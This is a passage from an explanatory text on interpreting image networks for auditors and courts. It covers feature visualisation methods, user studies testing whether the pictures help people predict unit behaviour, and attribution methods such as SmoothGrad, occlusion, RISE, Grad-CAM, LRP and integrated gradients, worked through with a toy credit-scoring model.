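Nguyen and colleagues have some evidence that the generator doesn't fully determine the pictures. They trained a classifier on photographs with swapped colour channels, and its pictures came out in the swapped colours, although the generator had learned from ordinary photographs. In another test, they searched for images that would make a captioning network produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches without birds. When they then edited the bird out of a real photograph, the network's caption still mentioned one, which confirmed a fault that the generated pictures had only suggested.

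Running a method on an untrained network shows part of what the method itself adds to the pictures. *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) makes pictures for a network with random weights as well as for trained ones. Any pattern in the untrained network's pictures can't come from training.

### One unit, several pictures

Even a good picture can be incomplete, because it shows only one example of what activates the unit. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit in GoogLeNet whose picture contains eyes and downward-curving edges. A viewer would probably conclude that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads.

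To check this, the article adds a *diversity term*. The program makes several pictures at once and maximises their activations plus a bonus for how much the pictures differ, which it measures by comparing which channels are active in the same places in each picture. For the dog unit, some of the new pictures have no eyes, and one has edges that curve upwards, but they all have the texture of fur. Real photographs that activate the unit support this reading, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. An auditor who had seen only the first picture would have given the unit the wrong name.

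However, the diversity term can put unrelated things into a picture, such as eyes, because it pushes the pictures to differ from one another. Nobody has established how different they should be.

Sometimes the pictures have nothing in common, as with the GoogLeNet unit for cats, foxes and cars. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) reports similar cases in ResNet50, another image classifier. One channel responds to burritos and dogs' bodies, another to mattresses and racing cars, and a third to submarines, lotion and bulbuls (a kind of songbird). No short label describes such a unit accurately. If a report calls the second channel "the racing car unit", a reader will not understand why it was active on a photograph of a bed.

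Because of this, *Feature Visualization* suggests that single units may be the wrong things to study. Activation maximisation works just as well on a combination of units, by maximising a weighted sum of their activations. It is hard to know which combinations to choose, since random ones are meaningful less often than single units. One current approach, used in *SALVE* (2025), is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to split the activations into many separate features, and then make a picture of each feature.

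### Real images instead

The strictest way to keep pictures natural is to use existing photographs instead of generating images. One can run the network on a large collection of photographs and show the ones that activate the unit most, often the top nine. The photographs contain no artefacts of a search, and the collection can also show what activates the unit only moderately.

A photograph contains many things at once. Nguyen and colleagues observe that if a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, we can't tell whether it responds to the bird or the branch. An optimised picture can sometimes separate the two, because nothing in the search favours drawing a branch unless it raises the activation.

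The nine images that activate a channel most strongly can also be too narrow a selection. Yosinski and colleagues describe a channel that, judging by its top nine images, detects dog faces. None of those images contains flowers, but when the researchers showed the network a new scene, the channel also responded to flowers on a blanket. The optimised pictures had partly shown this response to flowers. In vision transformers, which divide an image into small patches, whole photographs can be even less informative. According to *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), many early features respond to only a few patches, sometimes just one, so showing those patches alone is better.

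The two approaches also need different kinds of access. Finding real images requires a collection of photographs and a way to read the unit's activation, but not the weights. Making optimised pictures normally requires the gradient, and so in practice the weights, but no photographs unless a remedy uses them. A company that can't release its training photographs for privacy reasons could still let an auditor make optimised pictures.

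It makes sense to use both optimised pictures and ordinary inputs, forming a guess from one and checking it against the other. An optimised picture alone is weak evidence of what the network does with ordinary inputs, because it can be far more extreme than any of them. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) studies a network that predicts brain responses to images. An optimised image activated the predicted face area about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face did. According to the paper, this doesn't mean the network treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

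### From 2009 to vision transformers

*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced activation maximisation, with almost no restrictions on the image. According to the timeline in *Feature Visualization* (2017), several groups introduced remedies in 2015, including blurring, penalties on neighbouring pixels and random shifts, and researchers began to use generators in 2016. *Feature Visualization* itself combined Fourier space with random shifts and rotations, and its method became a standard one.

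That method does not work well on many newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that its pictures for a vision transformer contained far more high-frequency detail than photographs do. An image can be broken down into waves, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests lie). Their alternative, MACO, fixes all the magnitudes at their average over the photographs in ImageNet and lets the search change only the phases, which people mainly rely on to recognise objects. This keeps the high-frequency waves weak, so the picture can't fill up with fine noise.

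MACO adds the average mix of coarse and fine detail in natural photographs. It also uses random crops and a little noise. Removing these more than doubled the class score, from about 5 to 11.7, but made the pictures look less natural by Fel and colleagues' measures. The image that activates a class most is clearly not the one people find easiest to read. The team acknowledges that showing a spurious cue might require a picture that departs from the natural mix.

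In a user study by MACO's developers, 174 people saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and chose the one they thought activated a unit more. Those who had seen MACO pictures of the unit did better than those who had seen none, while pictures from the 2017 method made no significant difference. All the units were class outputs, and participants found the vision transformer the hardest network to predict. MACO is still in use. For example, *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses it to visualise the units that contributed to a prediction.

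VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, matches the activations of real images instead of maximising activation. It uses about 50 reference images, which are random photographs of a class or, for an inner unit, the image patches that activate it most. The program records how strongly each channel responds across these images, from weakest to strongest, and adjusts the picture until its activations have a similar spread. This discourages pictures crowded with, for example, twenty dog heads, which would produce too many strong activations. For inner units, VITAL also uses attribution scores to give less weight to activations that don't affect the unit, such as those for the grass behind an animal.

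The results are much easier to recognise, but they depend heavily on the reference images. Görgün and colleagues tested this by adding stray images from other classes to the reference set. A separate model that matches images to text identified the right class for 67% of the pictures made with a clean set, but only 47% of those made with 20 stray images. The network under study still classified more than 99% of the pictures correctly, so a check against that network alone would not have revealed the problem. Whoever chooses the reference images influences the picture, which matters if the company under review chooses them.

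Görgün and colleagues ran two user studies. In the first, 58 people rated VITAL's pictures well above those of the other methods. In the second, 42 people did a task like the one in the MACO study, and for inner units they were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the older Fourier method. These percentages are less impressive than they look, because in a pilot for the MACO study, people who had seen no pictures were right 83% of the time. The MACO team then made the task harder. Both teams were testing their own methods, so tests by independent researchers carry more weight.

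Vision transformers remain difficult to visualise. VITAL's pictures for "scorpion" and "water snake" in one vision transformer did not clearly show either animal. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, applied the same Fourier-based method to a vision transformer and to three convolutional networks, an older type whose units each respond to a small region of the image. The convolutional networks gave fairly distinct objects and parts. The transformer's pictures were more abstract and diffuse, which Zhu and Cangelosi attribute to the way it combines information from the whole image at once. They may be right, but the pictures could also be diffuse because the method suits transformers badly, and we can't tell from the pictures alone which explanation is correct.

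## Do these pictures tell people how the network behaves?

A clear picture isn't much use to a reviewer unless it helps them predict what the network will do with inputs they haven't seen yet. Researchers can test this by showing people pictures and asking them to make such predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, defines the usefulness of an explanation as

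P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it).

If people are right 60% of the time without a picture and 67% of the time with one, the picture raises their accuracy by seven percentage points. The comparison matters because people can often guess well without an explanation. In the MACO pilot, 83% were right without seeing any pictures.

### Choosing between two photographs

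Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first test of this kind on units inside a network, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel in GoogLeNet and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs they thought would activate the channel strongly. In some trials the examples were optimised pictures, made with the method from the 2017 Distill article, and in others real photographs from ImageNet.

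People chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised pictures (give or take 4 points) and 92% of the time with real photographs (give or take 2). Without any examples, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. So the optimised pictures helped a great deal, but the photographs helped more. This surprised the researchers, who had included photographs only as a baseline. People were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were almost four seconds faster.

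Only ten people took part in that experiment. A second one, with 23 people, found an even larger gap, 91% against 72%. It also compared people who knew this kind of network with people who didn't, and found no significant difference between them. An engineer who testifies about these pictures may therefore be no better at reading them than a juror, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest advantage for experts.

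Photographs arguably had an unfair advantage, since the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network treats natural inputs. This seems right for legal purposes. The system in Robert Dillon's case searched with photographs, so an explanation that only helps people predict its response to strange synthetic images would be of little use to him.

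A more serious limitation is that one of the two test photographs activated the channel about as strongly as any photograph does, and the other about as weakly. The 82% is therefore a best case, which is what the researchers set out to measure.

### Which part of the photograph matters?

The Distill article argued that optimised pictures separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely appears alongside the cause. If so, people who have seen these pictures should be able to predict how covering part of a photograph affects the unit's response. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this using photographs that strongly activated a channel in GoogLeNet. They made two copies of each photograph and placed a square patch on each copy, one where it reduced the activation most and the other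 where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the channel more.

People were right 60% of the time without examples and 67% of the time with optimised pictures. They did about as well with real photographs or a mixture of the two. Photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch were no better. A simple rule of choosing the copy that shows more of the main object would have scored 63% without any knowledge of the network.

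Carelessness among participants doesn't explain these low scores. The paper's two first authors, who had designed the task, also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers.

Together, the two experiments suggest that people often see that a test photograph resembles the examples without knowing which part of the resemblance matters to the network. Someone can match a dog to pictures of dogs without knowing whether the channel responds to eyes or fur. Lawyers want to know that kind of detail. In Dillon's case, a general sense that the unit responds to faces would not settle whether screen glare had affected the match.

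The study covered one network and one patch size, and some channels were much easier than others. The developers of MACO and VITAL have since reported better results for their own pictures on similar tasks.

### Larger networks, less extreme photographs

GoogLeNet dates from 2014, and newer networks might be easier to understand. Networks with more units could, for instance, give each feature its own unit. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the two-photograph task with nine networks. They had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights and were trained on between about one million and 400 million images. The study covered 767 units and gathered more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

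None of the networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and the most modern designs were slightly harder. On every network, people scored around 80% with real photographs and lower with optimised pictures.

The team then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by replacing the most extreme test photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of activation. These are still unusual, since only about 500 photographs in a collection of 50,000 would activate the unit more strongly. People shown optimised pictures did little better than guessing, and scores with real photographs also fell sharply. This is probably the most worrying result for a reviewer, because almost all the images a network receives in practice activate a given unit less strongly than these. People who have seen what activates a unit most still seem to know very little about how it responds to other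 images.

The team estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with experiments like these would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) has since introduced an automatic measure that correlates well with the human results.

### Right answers by elimination

The two-photograph task has a flaw, because people can choose correctly without knowing what the unit responds to. If the images that activate a unit least include ears of corn, for example, and one of the two test photographs shows corn, people can work out that the answer is the other photograph.

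Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested how much this matters. They replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the ranking, around 25,000th out of 50,000, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. If the task measured only understanding of the unit, people should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer called ViT-B/32. With 62 participants for ResNet50 and 46 for ViT-B/32, neither result is likely to be due to chance.

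The difference between these two baselines is enough to reverse the two networks' ranking. In the nine-network study, ResNet50 scored higher than ViT-B/32, by 83% to 80%. But ResNet50 is 23 points above its own baseline, while ViT-B/32 is 26 or 27 points above its own, depending on rounding.

The flaw does not overturn the finding that photographs help more than optimised pictures. In one version of the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, people saw a single strongly activating image, with no least activating images to help them rule out an answer. They still did better with a photograph (73%) than with an optimised picture (about 64%). The flaw doesn't affect the task with the covered patches either, because people never saw the least activating images in that task. But the control does show that a score of 82% doesn't mean people understood 82% of the units. If a vendor presents a figure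 like this, a reviewer should ask how people did with useless examples.

### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues designed two new tasks in which elimination does not help. They also tested features found with sparse autoencoders rather than testing single units. To choose features that matter for decisions, they took 559 photographs of different kinds of object and picked the three features that contributed most to the network's prediction for each photograph.

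For every feature, participants saw a MACO picture, nine real photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heat maps showing where in those photographs it was active. Because participants always saw all three together, the results don't show how much the MACO picture contributed.

In the first task, people saw a new photograph and clicked on the place where they thought the feature was. The researchers scored each click against a heat map of that photograph. Let p be the share of pixels that are no hotter than the one clicked, and m the same share for a pixel of average heat. The score is

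0.5 × p/m if p is less than m, and otherwise 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m).

Suppose 80% of the pixels are cooler than average, and someone clicks on a pixel hotter than 95% of the others. They score 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.15/0.20) = 0.875. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as the chance level, but random clicks on this map would average 0.35.

The second task asked people to describe the feature in a few words and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers then used a separate model, which compares text with images, to score how well each description fitted the parts of the nine photographs where the feature was most active. Descriptions of unrelated features score about 0.19, and the best descriptions score about 0.35. The researchers also measured the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

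The researchers recruited about 440 people and analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the checks. All six networks were vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which are general-purpose networks that developers adapt for many uses. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text. The pointing scores below are out of 100.

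| Network | Pointing | Fit of descriptions | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored lower on both tasks than ViT-B, which is about the same size. Their greater ability doesn't seem to explain this, because the scores had no significant correlation with how well the networks classified images or divided them into objects. With only six networks, though, a moderate correlation would be easy to miss. People did best with networks whose features were active in one compact region, perhaps because that gives them something definite to point at or name.

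People were most confident about DINOv2, yet it came last for pointing and for agreement, and second to last for the fit of the descriptions. The differences in confidence were small, so this isn't strong evidence that DINOv2 in particular misleads people. But it does suggest that confidence is not a good guide to accuracy. An expert who feels sure what a feature represents could easily be wrong, and so could a judge who finds the expert's reading obvious.

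The pointing scores also depend on the heat maps being correct, and heat maps are attributions, which themselves need testing. When the researchers rescored the same clicks with a different kind of heat map, ViT-B stayed in first place, but its lead over CLIP and DINOv3 shrank from more than six points to less than two. The evidence that people understood ViT-B better than DINOv2 and SigLIP is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence that they understood it better than CLIP and DINOv3 is weaker. The chance level also doesn't show how people would have done with no explanation. They might have done quite well by clicking on the main object.

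### A different route through the network

In all these experiments, people's scores depended on both the pictures and how well people read them. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) describes a check that needs no volunteers. The researchers fed the optimised pictures back into the network and looked at which units became active on the way to the output.

Photographs of cats share features such as paws and whiskers, so they should activate many of the same units in the layers before the "cat" output. If the optimised picture for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate those units too. The researchers ran this check on class outputs of GoogLeNet, because nobody disputes what those outputs should respond to. For each layer, they measured how similar the activations were for two images, then rescaled the results so that 1 is the similarity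 between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

Throughout roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the optimised pictures scored close to 0. In these layers, the network processed a picture made for "cat" about as differently from real cats as it did a photograph of a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since a drawing of a cat has different edges and colours from a photograph of one. But the mismatch continued well into the middle layers, where one would expect parts of a cat to affect the processing.

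Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar image would fail such a check. They ran it with photographs from two other collections, one of which contained none of the classes that GoogLeNet had learned. Even in that collection, photographs of the same kind of thing resembled each other far more than the optimised pictures resembled photographs of their class, in all but the last few layers. Ordinary unfamiliarity is therefore not enough to explain the result, though the optimised pictures may simply be much stranger than any photograph.

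Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one network and the 2017 method alone. It is also hard to reconcile fully with the finding that people scored 82% using pictures made by that method. The network might process a picture in an unusual way even if the picture contains a pattern that matters in photographs. But anyone who claims that a picture shows how the network normally recognises something now has to explain why the network processes the picture so differently than photographs.

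Passing the check wouldn't prove much either, because the check can't reveal that a unit relies on a spurious cue. Suppose all the cows in the training data stand on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow in a meadow would pass, because it activates the same units as the training photographs, but a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

### What the strongest response leaves open

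Geirhos and colleagues also proved a theorem about whether even an ideal visualisation of a unit would let someone predict the unit's response to another input. Such a visualisation would show the inputs that activate the unit most and least, along with the two activations.

Suppose two units each respond to the brightness of a single pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The first unit's activation stays at 0 up to medium grey, then climbs steadily to 1 at white. The second unit's activation climbs steadily from 0 at black to 1 at medium grey and stays there. A black pixel gives both units their lowest activation and a white pixel their highest, so both can have the same pair of pictures. But for a medium grey pixel, the first unit's activation is 0 and the second's is 1. Someone who has seen only the pictures can guess 0.5 and be wrong by half the range for either unit, and any other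 guess would be further off for one of them.

The theorem extends this to neural networks in general. For any unit and any rule people use to predict activations from its pictures, there is another possible unit with the same pictures for which the prediction is off by at least half the range on some input. People could guarantee an error no larger than that by always guessing the midpoint. Even with the pictures, they can't be sure whether a new input's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

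People can learn more from the pictures when they already know a lot about the unit. If they know that its response is a straight line in a single input, the two extremes determine everything in between. Similarly, the picture of the unit with weights 3 and −4 was informative because we already knew that the unit only multiplies and adds, and had only its weights left to learn. Nobody knows that much about a unit deep inside a large network.

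This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that the pictures usually mislead. Units that behave unexpectedly between the extremes may be rare in networks trained on real photographs, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how rare. They also point out that people can do better than chance on some units without contradicting the theorem. But people have no known way to tell in advance whether they are looking at one of those units. Real photographs have the same problem, because the nine that activate a unit most also leave its response to other inputs open. The only remedy is to run the network on more of those inputs.

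### Pictures as guesses

Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualisation a useful tool for analysing what happens inside a network. They recommend it for exploring but not for confirming, and always together with other methods such as real photographs. *Feature Visualization* had already said that the method would never be enough on its own. But Geirhos and colleagues advise outside auditors not to rely on the pictures, because a model's owner can alter them while barely changing how the model treats ordinary photographs.

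The distinction between exploring and confirming makes sense because mistakes have different consequences in each. An engineer who gets a wrong idea about a unit from a picture wastes an afternoon on a test that disproves it. If a court accepts the same picture as proof of why a system matched two faces, that explanation may never be tested.

Suppose an auditor of a face recognition system makes a picture for one of its units and sees a fine grid, like the one that appears when somebody photographs a screen. The grid is a good reason to run a test, but it isn't evidence that the system has ever matched two people because of a grid. The auditor could photograph fifty faces directly, photograph the same faces displayed on a screen, and compare both the unit's activations and the candidates the system returns. If the screen photographs bring up different candidates, the auditor can report how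 often this happened, and that finding would stand even if the original picture had been misleading.

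## How do attribution methods score the parts of an input?

An auditor may know that a face recognition network responds to the grid of a computer screen without knowing whether a grid affected a particular match. Attribution methods score how much each part of the input contributed to the network's output in a single case like this. The output being explained must be a single number, such as the score for "dog" or, in Robert Dillon's case, the closeness of the search image to his photograph.

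Attribution methods use different definitions of how much each part of an input counted, so they can give those parts different scores for the same decision even when the arithmetic is correct. A very small credit model can show this.

### A refusal with two sufficient reasons

Suppose a lender checks credit files for two adverse entries, a court judgment for debt (x₁) and a default on a loan (x₂). Each is 1 if it is in the file and 0 if it isn't. The risk score is

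min(1, x₁ + x₂),

which means the sum of the two, capped at 1. The lender refuses anyone who scores 1, so either entry is enough. Our applicant has both. Her file is (1, 1), her score is 1 and she gets no loan. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a tiny network that behaves like this to show where several attribution methods fail.

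A lawyer would probably begin with the "but for" test, under which an entry caused the refusal only if the lender would have approved her without it. Removing just the court judgment or just the default would not have changed the decision, because the other entry was enough for a refusal. Neither is therefore a but-for cause, although an applicant with a clean file would have got the loan. Lawyers know this problem from cases where two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Courts often make an exception to the test in those cases, since otherwise nobody would be liable.

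### Small changes: gradient maps and SmoothGrad

The simplest attribution method uses the gradient of the output for each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a model that just multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. In such a model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how important the pixel is. Real networks are more complicated, but for images very close to the one in question they behave almost like this simple model, with the gradients as the weights. To make a saliency map from them, a program does the following:

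1. Run the network on the photograph and choose an output, such as the score for "dog".
2. Compute the gradient of that output for every pixel, which takes a single pass back through the network.
3. Drop the plus and minus signs and, in a colour photograph, keep the largest of the red, green and blue values at each pixel.
4. Draw the results as a heat map.

A bright spot on the map means that a tiny change to that pixel would change the score a lot. The map doesn't show whether a brighter pixel would raise or lower the score, because step 3 discards the signs. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) found that discarding the signs made clearer pictures for ImageNet photographs. It also recommends capping the highest values, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black. Both choices are reasonable, but they affect what a viewer notices.

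For the applicant with two entries, both gradients are 0. Her entries add up to 2, well above the cap, so lowering one of them to 0.99 gives a sum of 1.99 and leaves the score at 1. (A real file can't contain a fraction of a court judgment, but the formula accepts fractions, and gradients depend on them.) Engineers call this lack of response saturation. It also affected the toy lender's applicant whose score was stuck at zero. Someone who relied on the gradients alone would wrongly conclude that nothing in the file mattered.

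Gradient maps of photographs also tend to look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspect that the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that look identical to a person. They changed a photograph so slightly that nobody could see the difference, and the gradients for one of its pixels changed considerably along the way. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the photograph, makes a gradient map, repeats this n times and averages the maps:

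SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σ gradient(x + noise).

They got the best-looking maps with noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They chose these settings by eye because they had no correct map to compare with. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that if the average keeps the signs, it is exactly the gradient of a different model, whose output is the original network's average output over noisy copies of the input. A SmoothGrad map therefore describes a smoothed version of the network that made the decision.

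SmoothGrad doesn't solve saturation. With 20% noise, only about 2 in 10,000 copies of the applicant's file fall below the cap, where the gradients are 1. The average gradient for each entry is therefore about 0.0002, and a program that used 50 copies would almost certainly report 0.

### Hiding parts: occlusion and RISE

Another approach, called occlusion, hides part of the input and measures how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top label became "tennis ball".

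The second example was a photograph of a car with writing on it. The most active channel in a late layer responded to the writing, but the output depended most on the wheel. So even an accurate picture of what one channel responds to can mislead a reader about which part of the photograph most affected the output.

For a single input, the formula is

score of part i = f(x) − f(x with part i hidden).

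This method is close to the "but for" test, and it gives the same answer in the credit example. Hiding only the judgment or only the default leaves the score at 1, so both entries get an attribution of 0. Hiding both would lower the score to 0, but the program hides only one part at a time. The same can happen with a photograph of a face if either eye is enough for a match.

Someone also has to decide how to hide each part of the input. The obvious way to hide an adverse entry is to remove it from the file. Income is harder to hide, because setting it to zero describes an applicant with no income rather than one whose income is unknown. Covering part of a photograph with a grey square isn't neutral either, since the network processes the square like any other part of the image.

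Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many parts at once, in random combinations:

1. Take a coarse grid and decide at random, for each cell, whether to keep it or black it out.
2. Enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph, with soft edges, and shift it by a random amount.
3. Lay this mask over the photograph, run the network and record the score.
4. Repeat many times with new masks.
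5. Give each pixel the average score from the runs in which the mask kept it.

In symbols, with M for the mask, the score of pixel p is

E[ f(x masked by M), given that M keeps p ],

where E means the average over random masks. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes, this is exact only if one ignores the soft edges, which dim some pixels without removing them. The coarse grid is there for a reason. Masking pixels one by one can make the output jump erratically, and there are far too many possible masks to sample properly.

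In the credit example, a mask can keep both entries, only the judgment, only the default, or neither, and the model's scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0 respectively. The score is 1 whenever the mask keeps the judgment, so RISE gives the judgment a value of 1. The default gets 1 for the same reason. RISE therefore detects that both entries matter, which one-at-a-time occlusion misses. If the file also contains a phone number that the model ignores, and all masks are equally likely, the phone number gets 0.75, the average score over all masks. Since an irrelevant entry can get 0.75, a RISE value is meaningful only in comparison with the rest of the same map.

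In an example from Petsiuk and colleagues, ResNet50 wrongly detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, perhaps because the training data contained few black sheep.

### Locating evidence in late layers: Grad-CAM

The later layers of a convolutional network, which tend to respond to parts of objects, still keep track of roughly where in the photograph each part is. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, uses the last layer that does so. Each channel in that layer has a grid of activations, one for each region of the photograph. Call the grid for channel k Aₖ, and the score for the chosen label y. The method has two steps:

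wₖ = the average, over all positions, of the gradient of y for Aₖ

map = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

The weight wₖ estimates how strongly channel k supports the label. Multiplying it by the channel's activations shows where that support comes from.

For example, the last layer might have only two channels, on a two-by-two grid. One responds to dogs' faces, with an activation of 4 in the top left cell. The other responds to grass, with an activation of 3 in both bottom cells. If their weights for "dog" are 0.5 and −0.1, the top left cell gets 0.5 × 4 = 2 and the bottom cells get −0.1 × 3 = −0.3 each. The formula replaces negative values with zero, so only the dog's face lights up, and the viewer can't see that the grass counted slightly against "dog".

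Grad-CAM's advantage is that its map depends clearly on the label. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues got a map for "tiger cat" that covered only the cat and a map for "boxer" that covered only the dog. Guided backpropagation, an older method that modifies the gradients, gave almost the same map for both labels. Grad-CAM's maps looked very similar to occlusion maps but took far less computing.

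However, the maps are coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid is 14 by 14, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels in a photograph 224 pixels wide. Software usually stretches the grid smoothly over the photograph, which makes the map look more precise than it is. In a small picture of a face, an eye and the glare next to it could easily share a cell.

Grad-CAM can't score the applicant's two entries, because a credit file has no layout and the model has no grid.

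### Passing the score backwards: layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output score and passes it back through the network, layer by layer, until all of it has reached the inputs. The share that arrives at a unit is its relevance. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total to stay the same in every layer. In their basic rule, a unit k hands its relevance Rₖ back to the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

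relevance passed from k to i = Rₖ × (aᵢwᵢₖ) / (sum of the same products for all units feeding into k),

where aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢₖ is the weight on it.

To use this rule on the credit model, we need to know how the lender built the network. The lender might have used two inner units, u = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and v = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), with u − v as the output. Subtracting v removes whatever exceeds the cap. For our applicant, u is 2, v is 1 and the output is 1.

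We start with a relevance of 1 at the output. Units u and v contributed 2 and −1, which add up to 1, so u receives a relevance of 2 and v receives −1. Both entries contributed equally to each unit, so each entry receives 1 from u and −0.5 from v, for a total of 0.5.

Suppose the lender had instead built the network with one inner unit, h = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), which is active only for a clean file, and with 1 − h as the output. Every possible file gets the same score as before. But for our applicant h is 0, so the rule divides zero by zero. The usual fix is to add a small number to the bottom of the fraction. Then h receives no relevance, so both entries get 0 even though the score is 1.

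Two lenders could therefore treat every applicant identically and still give this applicant different explanations. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider this a defect. They argue that attributions should be the same for any two networks that give the same output for every input, a property they call implementation invariance. Gradients have this property, but LRP does not. For a reviewer, the reasons an applicant hears should not depend on how the network is built.

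LRP is also a family of methods. Bach and colleagues define it by constraints and accept that different procedures can satisfy them. According to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), engineers use different rules for different layers. If the rule also lets constants absorb relevance, both entries get 0 in the network with two inner units as well. An LRP map is hard to assess without knowing which rules produced it.

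DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, passes back the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for a reference input. If the reference is a clean file, then in the network with one inner unit, h falls from 1 to 0 and the output rises from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT credits the whole rise to the change in h and splits it equally between the two entries, giving each 0.5. It avoids the division by zero because it uses the change in h, which is not zero even though h ends at 0. But Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT, too, can give different results for networks that always have the same outputs.

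### Sharing out the score: integrated gradients and SHAP

If a score is a sum to divide among the inputs, the shares ought to add up to it. This property is called *completeness*: the attributions add up to the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for the baseline. If φᵢ is the attribution to input i, f the network's output, x the input and x′ the baseline, then

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x′).

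The attribution for the toy lender's refused applicant was complete because two points for income and four for debts added up to her whole shortfall of six. Gradients and occlusion aren't complete in the credit example. Each gives attributions that add up to 0, but the applicant scored 1 and a clean file would have scored 0, so a complete attribution would add up to 1.

A second property, *linearity*, concerns models built from other models. If a lender's score is a weighted sum of the scores from two models, the attributions should be the same weighted sum of the two models' attributions:

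φᵢ(a·f₁ + b·f₂) = a·φᵢ(f₁) + b·φᵢ(f₂).

Suppose a lender uses 70% of one agency's score and 30% of another's. With a linear method, an auditor can explain each agency's score separately and combine the results in the same proportions.

Completeness and linearity don't determine how to divide the score among the inputs. A method that always gave all the credit to the first input in a fixed order would satisfy both properties, but the division would be unfair.

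*Integrated gradients*, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, avoids saturation by not looking only at the end point. A program starts at the baseline and changes all the inputs gradually and in proportion until it reaches the actual input. It computes the gradients along the way, averages them, and multiplies each average by how far that input moved:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [gradient of f for input i at x′ + t(x − x′)] dt.

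Here t is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the input, and the integral is the average over all values of t from 0 to 1. In practice, a program approximates the integral with between 20 and 300 points. Completeness can be used to check the arithmetic, because if the scores don't add up to the right total, the program probably used too few points.

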